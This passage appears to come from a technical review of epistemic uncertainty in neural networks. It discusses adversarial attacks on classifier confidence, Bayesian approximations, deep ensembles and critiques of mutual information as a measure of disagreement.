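| One MobileNetV2, softmax probability | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% |
| The same MobileNetV2, variance over dropout passes | 12.0% | 37.1% | 62.4% |

A single ResNet-50 misclassifies 24.0% of the test photos, so choosing predictions at random would also give an average error of 24.0%. At the smaller limit, its confidence was already worse than random. The ensemble of five misclassifies 22.4%, so its confidence was still better than random at that limit. At the larger limit, every score in the table was much worse than random, and doubling the ensemble to ten networks made almost no difference.

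The smaller limit is less dangerous in practice than it may seem, because it allows a change of only about an eighth of one brightness level, which saving the photo in an ordinary 8-bit format would round away. The larger limit allows a change of about 1.3 levels, which rounding may not remove and no person would see.

The MobileNetV2 rows come closest to comparing a single network's softmax output with a measure of disagreement under an informed attack. That measure, variance, is closely related to mutual information, and it held up no better than the softmax output. The attack in that row targeted the softmax output with dropout off. Attacking the variance directly did less damage (32.2% and 45.3%), so the attacker did not need to know that the defender was measuring disagreement.

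For deep ensembles, however, Galil and El-Yaniv scored confidence by the average softmax probability, and mutual information could respond differently. If all five members of an ensemble moved to (0.6, 0.4) on the tabby and to (0.1, 0.9) on the sphynx, mutual information would be 0 for both photos, so it would neither flag the mistake nor rank it as the safer prediction.

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack also has a practical weakness, because the attacker has to know which predictions are wrong. They point out that another accurate model could supply approximate labels, and that some attackers wouldn't need labels. Someone trying to ruin a lender, for example, could raise its model's confidence in every approval.

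### Keeping the ensemble secret

An alteration that fools one member will leave the others unaffected only if it does not transfer between networks. Galil and El-Yaniv tested this by applying alterations prepared on substitute models to an ensemble of five ResNet-50s whose weights the attacker never saw. At a limit of 0.005, the ensemble's average error rose from 6.4% to 27.9% when the substitutes were other ResNet-50s, and to 18.2% when they had different architectures. An attacker with full access to the ensemble had raised it to 52.3%. Different weights therefore gave partial protection, and a different architecture gave more. At a limit of 0.05, about 13 brightness levels, alterations from both kinds of substitute made the ensemble's confidence worse than random.

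Recent work on detection tends to assume a well-informed attacker. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) calls testing against an adaptive attacker "crucial" and assumes one who knows everything about the defence except a secret string of bits. In a deep ensemble, the closest equivalent to that secret is the weights, but an attacker who trains similar networks can do much of the damage without knowing them.

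Attacks on uncertainty estimates have also become more general. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) show how an attacker can steer a Bayesian model's entropy, or its entire predictive distribution, towards a chosen target. The attacks need only samples from the model, so they also apply when the posterior is intractable. Arce and colleagues observe that most earlier work tested Bayesian models only against attacks on the prediction itself, which may be why claims of robustness persisted.

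The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from manipulated examples with correct labels. It protects predicted labels better than uncertainty estimates. In Galil and El-Yaniv's experiments, it cut an EfficientNet's average error under attack from 29.2% to 14.5% at the smaller limit. At the larger limit, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one (57.0% against 55.3%). *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) likewise found that alterations aimed at entropy degraded an adversarially trained model that was nominally robust to standard attacks.

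## How much of the posterior do practical approximations capture?

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo held up better than Monte Carlo dropout against the attacks of Feng and colleagues, although both methods approximate the posterior over a network's weights. The choice of method affects mutual information. If a method supplies only one setting of the weights, predictive entropy equals average member entropy, and mutual information is 0 for every input, even unfamiliar ones. A method therefore has to supply many plausible settings, and where in weight space it finds them determines how much their predictions disagree.

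### How each method finds plausible weights

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution and adjusts it until it fits as well as it can. In a common version, each weight has its own Gaussian, independent of the others. Training chooses the means and variances that minimise the KL divergence from this approximation to the posterior. Nobody has to compute the posterior for this, because minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising

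E[ln p(data | w)] − KL(approximation, prior)

where w stands for the weights and E averages over the approximation. The expected log-likelihood rewards weights that predict the training labels, while the divergence keeps the approximation close to the prior. Every weight now needs a variance as well as a mean, which doubles the number of trained parameters. The approximation can also leave out large parts of the posterior at little cost. Covering only one of two equally probable regions of weight space adds just ln 2, or 0.693 nats, to the divergence, however different the two regions' predictions are.

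Gal and Ghahramani (2016) interpreted Monte Carlo dropout as another form of variational inference, in which the approximation consists of thinned versions of one network. It requires only extra forward passes, but as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, the dropout rate sets both the strength of regularisation and the size of the uncertainty. Suppose the pet app gives a photo a 0.88 probability of being a cat when a single unit is on, and 0.12 when that unit is off. The mutual information is 0.326 at a dropout rate of 50% but 0.128 at 10%, even though the trained weights and data are the same.

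The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It fits a Gaussian centred on the network's weights. The variance is small in directions where the fit to the data worsens quickly and large where it hardly changes. A network with ten million weights would need a covariance matrix with 10¹⁴ entries, so practitioners simplify the matrix or treat only the last layer as uncertain. Even a last-layer version reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks, but it cannot help with feature collapse because every sample from the Gaussian uses the same features.

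In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) compared the mutual information from two of these one-network approaches on MNIST. The estimates were correlated, but those from influence functions were about ten times smaller than those from Monte Carlo dropout with a rate of 50%. Influence functions estimate how the trained weights would shift if a given training example counted slightly more. Jain and Bates used them to approximate 100 networks trained on randomly reweighted data, changing only the last two layers. They suspect the estimates were smaller because influence functions use a single trained network and so miss the randomness of training. But Monte Carlo dropout also needs only one training run, so the high dropout rate may explain the gap equally well.

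Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't assume a particular shape for the posterior. It moves randomly through weight space, following rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. One such method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) notes is often called the "gold standard" by researchers. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2021 study by Izmailov and colleagues that used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference and confirmed that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from the posterior.

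Deep ensembles have the weakest formal justification. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* points out that neither deep ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout directly minimises a divergence to the true posterior, and that neither would reach it even with unlimited computation. Adding ensemble members only gives a more precise estimate of the distribution of networks that the training procedure produces.

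### One solution or several

Despite this, deep ensembles have generally done better than approximate Bayesian methods in benchmarks of accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection. Fort and colleagues (2019) proposed that the shape of the loss explains this. A large network has many modes, which are separate sets of weights that fit the training data well, with regions of high loss between them. Variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout usually stay near a single mode, while networks trained from different seeds end up in different ones. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives the same reason for expecting ensembles to represent a posterior with several modes better than dropout or Laplace approximations do.

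Mutual information is the sum of the disagreement between the modes' average predictions and the average disagreement within a mode. Suppose the pet app's posterior has two equally probable modes. Weight settings in mode A give the sphynx a 0.99 or 0.90 probability of being a cat, and those in mode B give it 0.10 or 0.01. Within each mode, the two values are equally likely.

| Source of disagreement about the sphynx | Mutual information |
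|---|---|
| Within mode A, or within mode B | 0.022 |
| Between the average predictions of A and B | 0.480 |
| Whole posterior | 0.503 |

A method that samples perfectly from mode A would capture less than 5% of the mutual information. An ensemble of two networks would give between 0.37 and 0.64 if the networks were in different modes, but at most 0.022 if they were in the same one. With five networks, the chance that all end up in the same mode is 1 in 16.

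Wilson and Izmailov (2020) concluded that a deep ensemble is an approximate Bayesian average because it covers several modes of the posterior. They supported this with MultiSWAG, a hybrid of deep ensembles and SWAG. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that one network passes through late in training, so it stays within one mode. MultiSWAG combines the Gaussians from several independently trained networks, which removed much of SWAG's disadvantage relative to deep ensembles.

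An ensemble that reaches several modes may still weight them wrongly. If mode A had 95% of the posterior probability in the sphynx example, the true mutual information would be 0.133, but an ensemble whose training runs reached the two modes equally often would still give about 0.50. Separate modes may also make identical predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections gives different weights that compute the same function, so the second mode adds nothing to mutual information.

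Ensembles that use less compute often fail to reach different solutions. Snapshot ensembles save copies of one network at several points during training, and these copies usually stay in the same mode. BatchEnsemble gives each member a small modification of shared weights, but Gillis and Trappenberg reported in 2026 that the members make nearly identical predictions. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) found that disagreement can collapse even among independently trained networks when the networks are large.

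*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) says that deep ensembles tend to give better uncertainty estimates than Monte Carlo dropout and to be more robust when the model is misspecified. But the benchmarks behind such judgements mostly assess predictions and detection, not closeness to the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg also note that the ensembles' lead narrows once their members are properly calibrated. An ensemble could even detect unfamiliar inputs better by departing from the posterior, if the posterior itself detected them poorly.

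### Exact inference can also fail

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, studied how well the exact posterior detects out-of-distribution inputs. With suitable random weights, an infinitely wide network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior over these functions can be calculated exactly.

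A kernel k(x, x′) describes the prior by giving the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After training on inputs x₁ to xₙ, the variance of the function at a new input x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where the coefficients βᵢ depend on the kernel, the noise and the positions of the training inputs. The term k(x, x) is the uncertainty before any data, and the sum is how much the data reduce it. D'Angelo and Henning measured uncertainty by σ, the standard deviation. With constant noise variance v, the mutual information is ½ ln(1 + σ²/v), so it ranks inputs in the same order.

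The radial basis function (RBF) kernel has the same prior variance k(x, x) at every input, and its covariance fades with distance. Uncertainty therefore starts out equal everywhere and falls only near the training data. A different prior, such as one over straight lines f(x) = wx, can give quite different results from the same data. In this comparison, w has a standard Gaussian prior, the RBF kernel has a length scale of 1, and the only training point is at x = 1, with a noise variance of 0.02.

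| Input | Posterior variance, RBF kernel | Posterior variance, straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the training point) | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 0.639 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.982 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.176 |

Both columns are exact. A straight line through the origin must equal 0 at input 0, so that model has no uncertainty there, even without a training example. At −1, its uncertainty is the same as at the training point.

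The kernel of a ReLU network also lacks the properties that make the RBF kernel good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its prior uncertainty varies across inputs, and D'Angelo and Henning found no sign that its covariance depends on the distance between inputs. They trained models on 50 points in two concentric rings, where a good detector should be uncertain in the centre and in the gap between the rings. The RBF kernel and networks built from similar bump-shaped functions were uncertain there, but ReLU networks were not. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved much like their infinite counterparts, even at moderate widths. In a two-dimensional classification task, small ReLU networks agreed with one another in regions without training data.

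On images, however, the ReLU prior did about as well as the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning trained exact models to distinguish two handwritten digits, using 1,000 images and treating the classes as the numbers −1 and 1. The infinite ReLU network with one hidden layer separated these digits from the other eight with an AUROC of 88.4%, and from clothes with 99.5%. Of the RBF kernels they tried, the one that did best on the unfamiliar digits scored 89.2% on them and 97.9% on clothes. They suggest that the RBF kernel loses its advantage because distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images are. Their results show that exact inference does not guarantee good detection, but they do not show that it usually fails.

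A prior that is good for prediction may also be bad for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment, the training data were 35 noisy points from a sine wave. A model with a periodic prior had about half the squared error of one with an RBF kernel on new test points (0.014 against 0.029), but it was confident far beyond the range of the training data. That confidence is justified if the wave continues. A user who wanted high uncertainty on every unfamiliar input would have to use the RBF model, even though it predicts less accurately.

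Out-of-distribution detection therefore cannot measure how well a method approximates the posterior. If the exact posterior detects unfamiliar inputs badly, a method may detect them better because it is a worse approximation.

### A formula for large training sets

Jain and Bates approached the question from classical, non-Bayesian statistics. They proved that as the training set grows, the mutual information for a test input approaches

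I ≈ (1/2n) Σₖ σₖ² / pₖ

where n is the number of training examples and pₖ is the true probability of class k for this input. The quantity σₖ²/n is approximately the posterior variance of the predicted probability of class k. It comes from

σₖ² = gₖᵀ F⁻¹ gₖ

in which gₖ is the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how precisely one typical training example determines the weights. Uncertainty about a weight thus contributes only to the extent that the weight affects the prediction for this input.

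The proof expands the entropy around the posterior's mean prediction. The linear terms average to zero, and the quadratic terms give half the sum over classes of each probability's variance divided by its mean. The variance comes from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the true weights with covariance F⁻¹/n.

In the simplest case, the app ignores the photo and learns only the overall share of cats, p. Then σₖ² is p(1 − p) for both classes, the sum is 1, and the mutual information is 1/(2n). This is 0.005 after 100 photos, and doubling the number of photos halves it. In general, the same variance produces more mutual information when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. If the predicted probability of cat has a standard deviation of 0.04, the mutual information is 0.0032 when the true probability is 0.5 and 0.0168 when it is 0.95.

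The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true class probabilities and that the data can identify that setting. It also requires a smooth model, an invertible F, a prior with positive density around the true weights, class probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and posterior moments that stay controlled as n grows. Deep networks violate identifiability because swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. Jain and Bates concede that identifiability and a correct model both look like tenuous assumptions for such networks. The formula also describes a posterior that shrinks around a single solution, so it omits the disagreement between modes, which made up most of the total for the sphynx.

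### Resampled data and random seeds

Jain and Bates used a bootstrap to estimate the mutual information without a posterior. They gave every training example a random weight, trained a network on the reweighted data, repeated this many times, and computed mutual information across the resulting networks. Unlike ordinary resampling, this keeps every example in the training set. They proved that, under some assumptions, the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information tends to 1. In a simulation with logistic regression, 100 bootstrap fits and 100 posterior samples gave nearly the same uncertainty.

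Networks trained on differently reweighted data also differ in their random seeds, so Jain and Bates trained networks with several seeds on each reweighted dataset and split the bootstrap's mutual information in two, using the same algebra that separates modes. The resampling part is the disagreement between predictions from different datasets after averaging over seeds. The training part is the disagreement between seeds on the same dataset, averaged over datasets. A deep ensemble measures almost the same thing as the training part, since its members differ only in their seeds, but they are trained on the original data instead of reweighted data.

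They applied this to small photos from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, to 900 images of skin lesions (the ISIC dataset), and to news articles sorted into four topics (AG News). For each task, they fitted a line through the origin to the values for individual test inputs. The slopes in the table show how large the resampling part and the ensemble's mutual information typically are relative to the training part.

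| Dataset | Resampling part | Ensemble's mutual information | Rank correlation of ensemble and training part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

On CIFAR-10, training randomness had about five times the effect of resampling, and on the other datasets it had about twice the effect. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of an asymptotically correct estimate.

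Training randomness may dominate even more than the table shows. Averaging over ten seeds leaves about a tenth of the seed variance in each average, and this remainder looks like an effect of resampling. If Jain and Bates used plain averages, as their description implies, correcting for this would lower the resampling slope on CIFAR-10 from 0.21 to roughly 0.11. On ImageNet, where they used only four seeds, it would fall from 0.50 to roughly 0.25. But they trained the CIFAR-10 networks for only 15 passes through the data, to an accuracy of 83%, and longer training could change the proportions.

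This dominance, however, undermines the link to the posterior. The bootstrap theorem assumes that training almost exactly solves the equations for the best-fitting weights, and that these weights are unique when data are unlimited. Under those conditions, every seed would lead to nearly the same network, and the training part would be negligible. In the experiments the training part dominated, which is evidence that the conditions don't hold for these networks. The ensembles did capture most of the bootstrap estimate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this estimate is close to the Bayesian mutual information.

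Jain and Bates also suggest that someone who wants less uncertain predictions may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. More members would average out training randomness in the prediction, but the mutual information would stay about the same because the members would disagree as much as before.

### Two theorems against ensemble disagreement

Young draws a much less favourable conclusion from the role of training randomness. In his main example, a single fair coin flip determines which of two classes 90% of inputs of an unfamiliar kind belong to; the rest belong to the other class. The training examples are all of another kind, with random labels that are independent of the flip. More of this data gives no information about the flip, so the mutual information between the flip and an unfamiliar input's label stays at 0.368. Labelled examples of the unfamiliar kind would quickly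 reveal the result of the flip.

Young's Theorem 5 concerns networks that train on many simulated problems, each with its own coin flip, training set and test label. It has three conditions:

- The networks are flexible enough to represent the ideal Bayesian prediction, and that prediction is the only one with the lowest expected loss.
- With more training, networks from nearly all seeds approach this prediction.
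- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and is zero when all members are identical. Mutual information meets this condition.

By the theorem, the ensemble's expected disagreement then tends to 0, while the true epistemic uncertainty doesn't change. This happens because the best prediction without information on how the coin fell is a probability of 0.5 for each class, and networks trained from every seed learn to predict this. Members sampled from the true posterior would output 0.1 or 0.9, giving the correct mutual information of 0.368. In Young's experiment, the mutual information of eight small networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training.

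By the entropy identity, the uncertainty missing from the mutual information appears in the average member entropy, which rises to its maximum of 0.693. The softmax entropy of any one of these networks would therefore be high for the unfamiliar input. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble, by contrast, train on one dataset without labels for unfamiliar inputs, so nothing in their training teaches them to make less confident predictions on those inputs.

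Theorem 6 is closer to that case, although it covers only linear regression. The model predicts f(x) = x · w and has more weights than training examples. The labels contain no noise, and training follows the gradient of the squared error from random initial weights with variance α², in infinitely small steps, until the fit is perfect. Young proves that the variance of the ensemble's predictions at x is then

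α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that is perpendicular to every training input. Training never changes the weights in those directions, so they keep their initial random values. If the prior on the true weights is Gaussian with variance τ² in every direction, the exact posterior variance is τ² ‖Px‖². The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small.

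With two weights and a single training input (1, 0), training determines the first weight and does not change the second. At the input (1, 1), the ensemble's variance is 1 if α = 1 but only 0.01 if α = 0.1, while the true posterior variance under a prior with τ = 1 is 1 in both cases. Young tested the formula on ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights, trained on 20 examples. The measured variances differed from the predicted values by a median of 1.9%, and they matched the true posterior variance only where α equalled τ.

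Young concludes that disagreement depends on the training procedure and that true epistemic uncertainty appears in neither theorem's formula. For Theorem 6, this is true of the scale of the disagreement but not of how it ranks inputs. The error factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so the ensemble and the exact posterior rank inputs identically and would have the same AUROC. The ensemble would rank inputs incorrectly only if the prior allowed more variation in some directions than in others. In a nonlinear classifier, initialisation could presumably distort the ranking too, but the theorem doesn't cover that. Young argues, plausibly but without proof, that practical ensembles lie somewhere between the settings of his two theorems.

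### Errors that all members share

Both theorems concern the variation between trained networks, but the networks can also all make the same error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call this kind of error bias and argue that the usual methods misattribute it, making estimates of aleatoric uncertainty too high and those of epistemic uncertainty too low.

Suppose 95% of photos of a certain kind show dogs, but the app's architecture is too simple to capture the relevant detail, and all five ensemble members give dog a probability of only 0.6. Mutual information is then 0 and the average member entropy is 0.673, so the decomposition attributes all the uncertainty to ambiguous photos. But the true class frequencies have an entropy of only 0.199. The rest of the expected loss comes from the model, and mutual information does not measure it because all the members share the same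 limitation.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that each method captures only some of the sources of variance. A deep ensemble captures variance from random initialisation and the order of the training examples, but not from the choice of training set, which an ordinary bootstrap does capture. Two methods can therefore give different estimates of epistemic uncertainty for the same classifier, even when both are calculated correctly. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that such estimates are suitable for high-stakes decisions only if users fully understand what the estimates leave out.

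### Where the two readings conflict

Jain and Bates agree with Young that a deep ensemble measures the variation between training runs on fixed data. Some of their apparent disagreement comes from using different targets. Jain and Bates target the mutual information under a model whose weights the data can identify. This mutual information falls in proportion to 1/n. Young's target includes facts that only a different kind of data could reveal. His coin example violates the identifiability assumption, so their formula doesn't apply to it, and his result doesn't contradict theirs.

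Whether the uncertainty about the coin counts as epistemic depends on what kind of additional data one allows. Young objects that researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, but then measure it by a mutual information that may never fall. If data of any suitable kind count, the inconsistency disappears, because a few labels from the unfamiliar region would be enough to remove the uncertainty. D'Angelo and Henning had already noted that disagreement outside the range of the training data may persist even with infinite data, and they doubted whether "epistemic" was still the right word for it. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) argues that there is no "ground truth" epistemic uncertainty, since it increases when a model is allowed to fit the data more flexibly.

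The two readings conflict over whether disagreement caused by training randomness is evidence of ignorance. Jain and Bates treat it as the larger part of a correct estimate, while Young treats it as a by-product of optimisation. The CIFAR-10 ensembles of Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that it can be both evidence of ignorance and a by-product of optimisation. The members of each ensemble trained on the same data, so all of the mutual information came from training randomness, yet it fell by about 90% when the training set grew from a tenth of CIFAR-10 to all of it. Theorem 6 explains how this can happen. Each training input that points in a new direction removes that direction from Px, which leaves the initial weights less freedom to affect the prediction.

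On this evidence, an ensemble's mutual information is more trustworthy for ranking inputs than for measuring missing knowledge in nats. Anchored ensembles, proposed by Pearce and colleagues in 2020, can give the measured amount a clearer meaning. Training pulls each member towards its own random draw from a chosen prior, so the ensemble approximates Bayesian inference under that prior rather than taking its spread from an initialisation chosen to help training converge. The result still depends on the choice of prior, which in D'Angelo and Henning's experiments determined whether the model was uncertain in the gap between the two rings.

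## Is mutual information the right summary of disagreement?

Even if the ensemble members were exact draws from the posterior, we would still need to reduce their predictions to one number. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) that mutual information is the wrong measure to use. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and look for beliefs on which mutual information violates them.

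### Ignorance, spread and location

Let θ be the true share of cats among photos of a certain kind. The posterior is a distribution over θ, and each ensemble member provides one estimate of θ. The table gives the terms of the entropy identity for four such posteriors, in nats.

| Belief about θ | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, all values equally likely | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
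| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, all values equally likely | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.027 |
| Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85, all values equally likely | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.030 |

Wimmer and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to be highest for a uniform belief over the whole range of θ, which usually represents complete ignorance. But mutual information is more than three times as high for the belief that θ is either 0 or 1. Someone with that belief already knows that photos of this kind are never ambiguous, and only needs to learn which answer is correct. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

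Wimmer and colleagues also expect the measure to stay the same when a belief moves without changing shape. The last two beliefs in the table have the same shape, but the formula gives them slightly different mutual information, 0.039 and 0.043 bits. (The paper prints the second value as 0.08.) The effect is larger when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Two members that give cat probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have a mutual information of 0.005 nats, while two that give 0.89 and 0.99 have 0.026 nats.

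Another of their claims, that mutual information need not rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean, appears to be mistaken. Their example goes from two equally likely values, 0.45 and 0.95, to the uniform belief, which moves the mean from 0.70 to 0.50, and mutual information still rises, from 0.168 to 0.193. In general, predictive entropy depends only on the mean, so spreading a belief around the same mean leaves it unchanged. Because entropy is concave, splitting one guess into several with the same average can only lower the average member entropy, so mutual information cannot fall. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) repeats the claim when it presents an approximation of mutual information as better behaved in this respect.

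Two of the properties also conflict. A measure that always rises when beliefs spread out cannot be highest under complete ignorance, represented by the uniform belief. If each value θ in the uniform belief is replaced by 1 with probability θ and by 0 otherwise, the mean stays the same, but the belief spreads out so that θ is either 0 or 1. The measure must therefore be higher for this belief than for the uniform one. Wimmer and colleagues also state a weaker rule, that the measure must not fall when beliefs spread out, which a measure could satisfy by giving both beliefs the same value.

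### What the formula does measure

Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about a photo's label would fall, on average, if one learned θ exactly. Under the uniform belief, uncertainty would fall from 0.693 to 0.5, because most values of θ leave the label uncertain. Under the belief that θ is either 0 or 1, it would fall to 0. Mutual information therefore fits the idea of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part. The person with the uniform belief knows less about θ, but learning θ would improve their predictions less.

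Mutual information is also the expected amount of information that one label gives about θ, which is how the active-learning rule of Houlsby and colleagues uses it. Under the belief that θ is either 0 or 1, one label settles which. Under the uniform belief, one label gives only 0.193 nats on average, but more labels would keep adding information. Seven would give 0.716 nats on average, more than any number of labels could give under the other belief. Mutual information therefore measures the information expected from the next label rather than the total left to learn about θ.

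The mutual information between label and weights is the relevant quantity for active learning. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) tested several measures of epistemic uncertainty as selection rules on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their results indicate that a good rule has to capture this mutual information accurately, even where another measure fits their own definition of epistemic uncertainty.

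Because mutual information is based on logarithmic loss, it depends on where the members' probabilities lie between 0 and 1 as well as how far apart they are. If two members of a cat-or-dog classifier assign cat probabilities of 89% and 99%, they assign dog 11% and 1%, and logarithmic loss heavily penalises predicting 1% when the true chance is 11%. A user whose losses depend only on absolute differences in probability has a reason to prefer another measure.

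Wimmer and colleagues have a stronger case against treating average member entropy as the aleatoric uncertainty of an individual input. Under the uniform belief it is 0.5, although the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.693. It is an estimate that depends on what the learner knows. But if the prior is accurate, the estimate is right on average over the possible values of θ, and more training data would make it more precise without changing its expected value.

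In Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the average member entropy of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 started high and fell as the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the data. Exact inference with an accurate prior would not produce that trend on average, so the trend is evidence against the ensemble more than against the formula. They also shrank images to 3 by 3 pixels, expecting mutual information to rise somewhat. Accuracy fell sharply and average member entropy rose, but the ensembles' mutual information stayed very low. If the networks also trained on the shrunken images, as the description implies, a low value may be correct, because more images of that quality would not have helped much.

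### Ceilings on mutual information

A small ensemble limits the values that mutual information can take. The average q(k) includes member m's own probability with a weight of 1/M, so q(k) is at least pₘ(k)/M. The ratio pₘ(k)/q(k) is then at most M, and therefore

I = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln[pₘ(k)/q(k)] ≤ ln M

For K classes, the entropy identity gives another ceiling, where A is the average member entropy:

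I ≤ ln K − A

With five members and ten classes, mutual information can't exceed 1.609 nats or 2.303 − A, whichever is lower, where A is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The second limit is lower when A is above 0.693. If A is 2, mutual information can be at most 0.303.

Small ensembles also underestimate mutual information when the correct value is well below these ceilings. If θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the correct value is 0.693. Five random draws of θ give an estimate of 0 if they are all the same, 0.500 if they split four to one, and 0.673 if they split three to two. The average over all possible draws is 0.577, about 17% too low.

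In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out which other combinations of the two terms are impossible. When A is 0, every member is certain, so mutual information depends only on how the members split between classes. With five members and two classes, it can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673.

To find the limit between these points, Christensen and colleagues fix the predictive entropy and minimize A. If there are two classes and two members are both unsure, moving their probabilities of cat apart by equal amounts leaves the average unchanged and, because entropy is concave, lowers the sum of their entropies. Repeating this leaves at most one member unsure. That member's entropy is at most ln 2, so on the boundary A is at most (ln 2)/M, or 0.139 for five members. The proof covers only two classes, but they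 conjecture that the same kind of configuration marks the boundary for more classes, and their simulations support this.

The boundary matters most for confident predictions. Suppose five members give dog an average probability of 1%, which makes the predictive entropy 0.056. Mutual information is then at most 0.016, when four members give dog 0% and the fifth gives it 5%, and the remaining 0.040 is A. With 100 members, all 0.056 would be mutual information if one member gave dog 100% and the other 99 gave it 0%.

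With five members and two classes, A must exceed mutual information whenever the average probability of the leading class is above about 93%. With ten members, the threshold is about 98%. A reader who compares the two terms on a confident prediction could therefore conclude that its uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, even though any five networks with the same average prediction would have given that result. Christensen and colleagues suggest that this is one reason mutual information's share of the total falls in larger, more confident networks, but not the only one.

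### Do the two estimates separate in practice?

If the identity separated the two kinds of uncertainty, some images should have high mutual information and low average member entropy, and others the reverse. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), found few signs of this in large image classifiers. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested 18 of them on ImageNet, all starting from a ResNet-50. The identity applies to twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation, because they give several probability vectors per image or a distribution over such vectors.

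The rank correlation between mutual information and average member entropy was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are scarce in ImageNet, so networks have less data on them. Mucsányi and colleagues used a different decomposition to estimate that this scarcity accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

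No method was best at everything, even though Mucsányi and colleagues used whichever of up to 14 scores worked best for each method.

| Task on ImageNet | Best method |
|---|---|
| Detect mildly corrupted photos | Mahalanobis distance between features |
| Match disagreement between human labellers | Evidential deep learning |
| Give wrong predictions higher uncertainty than correct ones | Evidential deep learning |
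| Keep accuracy high by declining uncertain images | Deep ensemble |
| Give probabilities that match actual frequencies | Laplace approximation |

Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a distribution over probability vectors. It identified mistakes well but was less accurate, so it lost its lead when the score also depended on accuracy. The Mahalanobis method was trained on corrupted photos of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

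The Mahalanobis score and an ordinary network's softmax output had a rank correlation of only 0.15, which Mucsányi and colleagues consider a promising start for separating the two uncertainties. The pair is promising because the Mahalanobis score did well at detecting corrupted photos and the softmax output was about as good as most methods at matching human disagreement. Low correlation alone would not be enough, because random numbers would also be uncorrelated with entropy.

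High correlation doesn't prove that both scores measure the same thing, either. Suppose two members give dog probabilities of 0.5% and 1.5% for one photo, and 5% and 15% for another. One member's probability is three times the other's in both cases, but average member entropy rises from 0.055 for the first photo to 0.311 for the second, and mutual information rises from 0.001 to 0.014. In a test set with many easy photos and some hard ones, both scores will rise with difficulty. Toure and Stephens also cite a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates of the two uncertainties must be correlated. The benchmark therefore shows that the two scores provide little separate information about ordinary test images, but it doesn't show how much of this is due to the formula.

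### Ignorance that all members share

A network may also learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Suppose nearly all the cats in the training set lie on sofas and nearly all the dogs stand on grass. The background predicts the label so well that networks from every random seed may rely on it. All five members might then give a cat on grass a 0.99 probability of being a dog. Mutual information would be 0 and average member entropy 0.056, even though a modest number of photos of cats on grass would probably correct the mistake.

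No formula that uses only these predictions could detect the problem, because five networks that correctly recognised a dog could output the same numbers. Ignorance appears as disagreement only if training leads some members to learn a different rule, such as one based on ear shape.

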